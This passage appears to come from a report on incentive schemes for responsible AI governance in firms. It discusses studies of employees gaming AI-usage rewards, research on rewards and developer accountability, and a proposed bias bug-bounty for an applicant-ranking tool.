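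Rewards based on something easy to count also invite cheating. *When Less Is More* (2026) reports "substantial gaming" at a firm that used incentives to get employees to use an AI assistant. The study is not about compliance, but the problem is similar, because the firm could count queries much more easily than it could judge their usefulness. The certification bonuses that McCormack and colleagues heard about had the same weakness. *SCOR* recommends including ethical performance in executives' targets and combining the numbers with interviews to find out whether anything has really changed.

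Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* that sanctions reduce developers' own motivation to explain and justify their decisions, while rewards increase it if developers don't feel pressured by them. They based this model on psychological theory and were still planning the experiment to test it.

They suggest adapting the bug bounty, a payment to anyone who reports a flaw in software, to problems such as bias. This seems better than rewarding completed forms, because a colleague can check whether the reported problem exists. B could pay a bonus to any employee who finds a group of applicants that the tool ranks unfairly. The bonus would have to exclude faults in the employee's own work, or an engineer could profit by leaving one in and reporting it later.
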